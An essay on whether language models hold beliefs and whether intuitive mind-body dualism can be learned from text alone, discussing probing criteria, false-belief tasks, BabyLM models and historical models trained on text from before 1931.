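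Shanahan also hesitates to apply the language of consciousness to systems without bodies, because people developed that language while living together in a physical world. Yet he notes that people in every culture have talked about ghosts, spirits and angels, and that most of us can easily imagine a mind without a body. This habit may lead someone to say both that a dead grandmother loves her grandson and that a chatbot has an opinion about whether she does.

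Some argue that models can't believe anything because they only predict the next word. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, reply that a simple goal can produce a complex system. The same argument, they say, would make people "just next-child producers", because evolution selects for reproduction. A model may have to learn about writers' aims to predict what they will write, and some theories of the brain also treat prediction as its basic task. Most models now also go through post-training, so they are no longer trained only to predict the next word.

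Hussain and colleagues ask critics to apply the same standards to models and people. People make elementary mistakes too, and we don't conclude that they can't think. But Hussain and colleagues don't argue that models think, and they set aside objections that name a specific missing ability, such as connecting words to what they mean. If they are right, the fact that a model predicts the next word is a bad reason to say that it believes nothing about the grandmother, though we would still need a reason to say that it believes something.

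*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) finds no decisive argument against attributing mental states to models. It argues that our habit of describing models as knowing or believing things gives those descriptions some support, which evidence can overturn. A model that changes its answer with each new profile provides such evidence. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) also treats stability as crucial. It asks whether a model's outputs are stable enough that pursuing goals is the best explanation for them, and finds models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. A one-word answer about a dead woman is even weaker evidence, because it serves no obvious goal.

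### Looking inside the model

With people, researchers can encourage honest answers by paying for accuracy. Suppose someone states a probability x that an event will happen. She receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it does and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If she really thinks that the probability is p, she can expect to receive

p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²)

This is highest when x = p, so she does best by saying what she thinks. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this doesn't work with models, which can't receive money and may not care about it. It wouldn't work for people either on questions about life after death, because nobody could find out who had won.

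Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside the model for a state that marks statements as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. Researchers search for such states with a *probe*, a separate program that uses some of the numbers inside the model to estimate whether the model treats a statement as true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four criteria for calling a state belief-like, each of which can be met to varying degrees.

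The first is *accuracy*. The probe's readings should mostly be right about settled facts that the model ought to know. Researchers can't use disputed claims for this, so they would have to develop the probe on facts about cities or animals before applying it to the grandmother. But the probe may have learned to detect something that only coincides with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples include being both true and believed by most Westerners, and being accepted by the scientific community. Popular belief and scientific acceptance give the same results for a list of capital cities but differ on life after death, which most Americans believe in but which isn't an accepted scientific finding. The probe's reading could therefore depend on which one it had learned to detect.

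*Coherence* means that a probe's readings should be logically consistent. If it reads "John can still tell right from wrong" as false, it should read "John can no longer tell right from wrong" as true. Herrmann and Levinstein found that earlier probes did badly on such tests. One method was right over 80 per cent of the time about common facts, but only 40 to 60 per cent once the tests included negative sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

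*Uniformity* requires the same way of reading the model to work for every subject. Without it, a probe's success with statements about cities would be no evidence that it can read the model's view of the dead. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against uniformity. In one study, a model seemed to represent truth differently in positive and negative statements, even when both were about cities.

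The last criterion is *use*, which means that the state must affect what the model writes. Researchers can test this by altering the state. For example, if they change how a model represents the statement that umbrellas keep people dry, and the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain, it was probably using that representation. In the grandmother example, altering the state should change the model's answer about her love, and perhaps its advice on whether to tell her the family news, without changing its answers about vampires. The steering experiments by Kim and colleagues don't meet this standard, because steering raised the ratings of almost everything.

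A good probe could show whether the believer's profile changes the model's internal state or only its answer. If the probe still reads "she loves him" as false when the model answers "yes" as the churchgoer, the model is probably just writing what suits the character. If the reading changes to true, the profile has affected the state too, though the state might only mean "true according to this churchgoer". Herrmann and Levinstein warn that a probe can give coherent readings by tracking what is true in some imagined world. They also set no rule for how stable a belief must be over time, so a change of reading wouldn't by itself rule out belief.

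Schwitzgebel would say that a belief doesn't require any particular internal structure, because it is a pattern of dispositions. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many theories of belief don't require internal representations. They look inside models for practical reasons: a model's behaviour gives limited evidence, and researchers can inspect and change every number inside it, which they can't do with a person.

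### Two tendencies or two prompts?

Berent and Sansiveri say that their results do not imply that GPT has beliefs about bodies and minds, or any other mental states. They often put words such as "considers" in quotation marks when describing its answers. But they also write that GPT-3.5 has acquired a "belief that life ceases at death" alongside its dualist bias. They compare the model to people who have learned that thinking happens in the brain but remain "closet Dualists", and to Bering's extinctivists.

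When a person gives conflicting answers, we have good reasons to think she has two tendencies. She is one individual with one memory who could notice the conflict. Bering's extinctivists also hesitated before denying that a dead man still had thoughts and emotions. A person's tendencies may show outside the experiment too, for instance in whether she talks to her husband at his grave.

GPT-3.5 had no memory linking its answers about scans to its answers about death, and its training text came from many writers. Some may have written that scanners can't read thoughts, and others that death is the end. A model that learned to continue both kinds of text could give both answers even if no single writer held both views. Response times wouldn't help show what the model believes either, because a model that doesn't write out its reasoning does a fixed amount of computation for each token and can't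 hesitate as a person does.

The difference between people and models is easy to exaggerate, though. Hussain and colleagues ask us to apply the same standards to both, and people's answers also depend on the prompt. People attribute more to the dead after a story about a priest than after one about a doctor, and some of them may just be saying what suits the story. But similar behaviour doesn't show that a test measures the same thing in people and models. Van Dijk and colleagues discuss a test in which a child has to keep her own belief apart from a friend's false one. They say we know from experience what that takes, but it is far less clear what the same test measures in a model.

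Asking the brain-scan questions in several styles, such as a sermon, a novel and a biology lesson, could help show whether the model has two tendencies or is just responding to two prompts. If it gives thoughts lower scores than emotions in every style, the pattern doesn't depend on one kind of text. If it does so only in the biology lesson, the prompt better explains the pattern.

Researchers could also check whether a model that always answers "no" about the dead still gives "yes" a higher probability for thoughts than for hunger. Such a difference would be the closest equivalent to the extinctivists' answers, because both tendencies would affect the answer to a single question.

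The most informative test would be to change one answer and check whether the other changes too. Researchers could train a model to expect scans to detect thoughts as readily as anger, without mentioning death, and then repeat the afterlife probe. If the model had judged thoughts more likely than anger to survive death, and the training removed that difference, the two answers probably had a common source. If the difference remained, the model may have learned the answers separately.

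### Common misreadings

A model's "no" about life after death doesn't show that it is a physicalist, because someone who thinks that the mind isn't physical but dies with the body would also say "no" about John. Before calling a model a physicalist, researchers would need to see that it also ties thoughts to the living brain, which GPT-3.5 did not do consistently.

A model can appear dualist because it is reacting to one word, as GPT-3.5's response to the bare label "a thought" suggests. Researchers could test this by swapping the labels, calling John's anger a thought and his knowledge of right and wrong an emotion. If the low scores moved with the label, the model would be reacting to the word, but if they stayed with knowledge, dualism would be a more plausible explanation.

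Finally, a model may look convinced when its developers have only trained it to be cautious. This could explain why the models that Kim and colleagues tested leaned towards "no" when asked about life after death, since the question had no neutral option. Adding the option "nobody can know" would help to separate caution from conviction, because a model that says "no" only out of caution should switch to it.

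## Do the answers show that dualism can be learned from text alone?

Berent and Sansiveri tested GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 mainly to find out whether experience alone could produce intuitive dualism in people, or whether it also takes innate knowledge. Studies of people can't easily separate the two, because anyone old enough to answer the questions has both. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text but starts out knowing nothing about minds. If it acquires the dualist pattern anyway, experience may be enough.

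### The argument and what it rules out

Psychologists use the term *core knowledge* for inborn knowledge, including basic expectations about how objects move and about what other people want or believe. Paul Bloom has proposed that dualism comes from a tension between these two kinds of expectation. *Nativists* trace dualism to core knowledge. They can cite *Developmental and Cross-Cultural Evidence for Intuitive Dualism* (Chudek, McNamara and colleagues, 2013), which reports that Fijian villagers were at least as ready as Canadian children to say that a cartoon character had switched bodies.

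According to Berent and Sansiveri, even staunch nativists don't think that dualism itself is inborn, since it has no obvious survival value. Experience must play some part, as it does when a young bird with inborn constraints learns its song. The dispute is about whether experience is sufficient. Their argument has four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 has no innate knowledge of objects or minds.
2. It still shows a dualist pattern in its answers.
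3. So the pattern can be learned from experience without such knowledge.
4. So anyone who traces human dualism to innate knowledge now carries a heavier burden of proof.

The third step is about what a learner could do, and Berent and Sansiveri stress that it doesn't show how people actually become dualists. They combine these two questions into four possibilities.

| Can dualism be learned from experience alone? | How do people acquire it? | If a model shows dualism | If a model doesn't |
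|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | By learning alone | Remains possible | Remains possible if the model is a poor learner |
| Yes | By learning with innate help | Remains possible | Remains possible if the model is a poor learner |
| No | By learning alone | Already ruled out, since people are dualists | Already ruled out |
| No | By learning with innate help | Ruled out | Gains some support |

A positive result therefore rules out only the view that dualism cannot be acquired without innate help. People might still rely on such help even if they could have learned dualism without it. A negative result would be weak evidence for the nativist view because, as Berent and Sansiveri grant, a particular model may fail for reasons specific to that model. GPT-3, for example, had difficulty even adding one and one.

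Dualism is a single thing in the table, but people might learn one part of it from experience and need innate help with another. Sermons and philosophy books explicitly say that the mind is distinct from the body, and a model could easily learn to repeat this. Berent and Sansiveri asked about particular traits instead, because no religious doctrine obviously teaches that knowing right from wrong is less bodily than anger. Their argument depends on whether the model learned this finer distinction.

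### Who wrote the text?

GPT-3.5 learned from text written by people who may already have been dualists. If innate core knowledge leads people to think of thoughts as less bodily than anger, their writing would reflect this, and a model that learned to predict their writing would reproduce the pattern without having any core knowledge itself. The pattern would still come from people's innate knowledge.

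Berent and Sansiveri offer two possible explanations for why GPT-3.5 differed from people. The first is that people are better learners, perhaps because they think in a rule-based "language of thought" that models can't fully acquire. The second is that core knowledge amplifies dualism in people, and models can pick up the bias from human writing "precisely because humans are natural Dualists". They add that the second explanation would also account for why dualism appears in many cultures and is weaker in autistic people and in men.

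This reply makes the fourth step of their argument much weaker. How far a result should move us between two theories depends on how strongly each predicted it:

new odds = old odds × P(result | theory 1) / P(result | theory 2)

One theory is that dualism comes from core knowledge, and another is that people learn it entirely from their culture. If either is true, people write like dualists, so we should expect the pattern in a model trained on their writing. If the result has a probability of 0.8 under both theories, it doesn't change the odds between them. It would count against a third theory, that nobody could learn the finer distinctions from language even if dualists wrote all of it. If the result had a probability of 0.1 under that theory, it would multiply the odds of either of the others against it by eight.

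The objection is weaker if the question is how a child today might become a dualist. A child also learns from people who may be dualists, so if a model can pick up the pattern from what they write, a child might pick it up from what they say. This wouldn't explain how the pattern got into people's talk in the first place, and we can't learn that from a model trained on their writing.

### What GPT-3.5 started with and what it learned

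The first step of the argument, that a language model has no innate knowledge of objects or minds, is the safest. A model's settings are random before training, and nothing in its design refers to either. But it may have learned something about minds by the time researchers test it. If GPT-3.5 had learned both how objects behave and how people think, the tension that Bloom describes could have arisen in the model. Dualism would then be learnable, but the nativist account of what produces it would also be right, except for its claim that the two kinds of knowledge are inborn.

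It is uncertain how much of this knowledge models acquire. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) tests 12 core abilities, including intuitive physics, in models that process images as well as text. It finds deficits in these abilities, even though language models can beat human experts at tasks that require a lot of knowledge.

The second step is weaker because GPT-3.5 reacted mostly to the word "thought", and nativists never denied that people can learn how a word is used. Only one of the five brain-scan wordings gave good evidence that GPT-3.5 distinguished the traits themselves.

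In the afterlife probe, GPT-3.5 showed no dualist pattern. Berent and Sansiveri can reply that a failure to learn proves little, but if only successes count, no result could be evidence against learnability. In their abstract they call the divide "partly learnable", which fits the results better than their later statement that dualism is learnable without any innate biases. GPT-3.5 is also a poor test of learning "from text alone", because its answers may partly reflect its post-training.

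### The hammer and the vase

In *John and the Hammer Broke the Vase*, Biró uses image generators to make a similar argument about *agents*, things that act by their own will. We can say that John broke the vase or that the hammer broke the vase, but "John and the hammer broke the vase" sounds odd because John is an agent and the hammer is his tool. In November 2024, Biró gave sentences like these to Copilot and another generator. When a prompt mentioned both a person and a hammer, the generators by default drew the person using the hammer.

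They could draw the reverse if the prompt described it in detail. In August 2025, Copilot drew a hammer with eyes, a mouth and hands hitting John against the vase, as the prompt had specified. Biró compares such prompts to teaching people a "theologically correct" doctrine, which takes more effort than the ideas that come to mind unprompted.

When an idea appears in every culture, some researchers infer that it is innate. Biró answers that people everywhere could also arrive at it by learning in the same way from the same kind of evidence. If a generator can learn from data that hammers are not agents, the human mind might too. But he cautions that a language model is not a model of the human brain, and says that we don't know whether people are born with the distinction.

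His evidence is informal, since he shows selected pictures and doesn't count how often each result occurred. But his example suits the argument better than dualism does in one respect. Hammers really do need someone to swing them, and a learner could discover this from pictures of hammers whatever the photographer believed. We have no such pictures of what a dead person knows. Text about the dead records what its writers thought, so a model trained on it can learn about death only through their views.

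### The same question about false beliefs

Researchers have studied another part of the nativist debate in more detail, using the false belief task. In one story, David puts wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. A reader who keeps track of what David knows will expect him to look in the garage. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 192 such passages to 41 models whose weights are public, and compared the probabilities the models gave to the two locations with the answers of 613 people.

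Fourteen of the models answered differently depending on whether the character had seen the move. The best models were right 74.5 per cent of the time, and people were right 82.7 per cent of the time. The character's knowledge affected people's answers considerably more than any model's, and no model's answers fully accounted for the effect on people.

Both people and models were also more likely to choose the old location when the last sentence said that David "thinks" the wine is somewhere than when it said that he goes to get it. Unlike with the first effect, the size of this effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for the models. Trott and colleagues suggest that models can learn this effect from how writers use "thinks", which often introduces something uncertain or false, whereas the main task may require keeping track of who knows what.

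GPT-3.5's answers about John look more like the effect of "thinks", because they depended so much on one word. Researchers could also use the method to study dualism, by giving the 80 traits to dozens of open models and seeing where the human trait effect falls among theirs. If it fell in the middle, the statistics of language could in principle account for it. If it were larger than in any model, the effect in people would probably have some other source, though this could be their experience of bodies and funerals rather than something innate.

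Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tracked performance on the same task during training. They used two model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia, whose developers have released copies from many points in training. The Pythia models, which were trained on about a tenth as much text as the OLMo 2 models, stayed at chance at every size. The two larger OLMo 2 models improved only late in training.

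Even then, the largest model was inconsistent. It usually identified correctly where the wine was at the beginning and end, and who had moved it, but not who had first put it away. Before post-training, it also did worse than chance on false beliefs when the last sentence left out "thinks". Post-training improved this markedly, and may also explain some of the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

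Copies of a model saved at different points in training could also show what it learns first. If thoughts and emotions began to get different scores before the model could answer simple questions about John, such as whether he is alive, the difference would probably come from word association. If the difference appeared only once the model could follow the story, it would be more plausible that the model had learned something about minds.

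### A child's share of language

Berent and Sansiveri conclude that the evidence available to humans is enough to learn some dualist intuitions. But no person has read all the text GPT-3.5 was trained on. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), successful language models need hundreds of times more language than a typical person encounters in a lifetime. The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train models on much less. Its larger dataset has about 100 million words, which *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes as roughly what an English-speaking child receives by age 12.

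A dualist pattern in such a model would be much better evidence than one in GPT-3.5. But these models may lack the basic knowledge that the test requires. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that most entries scored near chance (50 per cent) on a test of basic world knowledge and the best scored 58.4 per cent. A model that can't tell plausible events from implausible ones is unlikely to interpret a question about a dead man's abilities correctly, so the absence of a dualist pattern would again prove little.

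A hundred-million-word collection can also be unrealistic in its content. The collection includes children's television subtitles and recordings of adults talking to children, but also simplified Wikipedia articles, which few toddlers hear. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant* (2026) finds no shared understanding of what a realistic collection would be, and says that such training often relies on oversimplified assumptions about how children learn.

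*Baby Scale* (2026) comes closer to a real child's experience by training models on the language that individual children heard. It also sensibly tests them only on questions whose every word appeared in the training data. In a study of dualism, that rule would exclude questions about brain scans, but probably not the question of whether Baby Mouse is still hungry. No one appears to have asked that question of a model trained on only as much language as a child hears.

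### Removing dualist text

Another way to test the copying objection is to remove dualist writing from the training data. Susan Schneider and Ed Turner proposed a similar test for machine consciousness, as *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) explains. They would count a system's descriptions of consciousness as evidence only if it hadn't been trained on such descriptions. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) points out that deleting every mention of consciousness wouldn't be enough, because any talk of thinking, perceiving or understanding reintroduces the idea.

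Dualism is also hard to remove from a model's training text. A researcher could delete sermons, ghost stories and philosophy, but ordinary phrases such as "her mind was elsewhere" also separate mind from body. If she deleted those too, the model might not learn what a thought is. A more practical test would be to train several copies of a model, leaving a different kind of text out of each, such as religious writing from one and articles about brain scans from another. If the trait effect disappeared only in the copy trained without articles about brain scans, GPT-3.5's answers would seem to reflect what it had learned about scanners.

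### Older text and text from other cultures

Models trained on old books provide a rough version of this experiment. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. The people who wrote that text had never heard of fMRI. The text contains 260 billion tokens, or about 2,600 for every word a child hears by the age of 12, so the model can't show what a child could learn. But Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and the same amount of computation. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page offers the twin for controlled comparisons.

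Researchers could ask both models about an exact copy of John's body, and about what he can do after he dies. The base version of talkie would be the better choice, because the chat version learned partly from the judgements of a Claude model and from conversations with another. Underwood and colleagues found that, of the models they scored by probability, the base version was the best at recognising authentic answers from the past. A researcher would also use probability to score its answers about John.

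A difference between the twins would still be hard to interpret. The old text contains many scanning errors, covers different subjects from the modern text, and includes some later facts, so talkie has information about the United Nations. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, warn that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff date, and that talking to a historical model doesn't establish what people at the time believed. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, avoid one of these problems by limiting the vocabulary of their model's instruction training to words from historical documents.

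English books from 1900 also come from a largely Christian culture. The classical Chinese model described in *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which has a knowledge cutoff, would offer a greater contrast. But Chudek and colleagues cite evidence of dualist thinking in ancient Chinese texts, so any dualist pattern in this model's answers might also be copied from its training text. Some of the most useful contrasts come from communities, such as the Vezo of Madagascar, that have not produced the billions of written words needed to train a model.

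No one appears to have asked any of these historical models the questions about John or Bill's grandmother. If the Chinese and English models ranked the traits differently, their rankings would depend at least partly on what people in each culture wrote. If both ranked love above hunger, the writers might share an innate bias, or they might have learned the same thing from watching people live and die.
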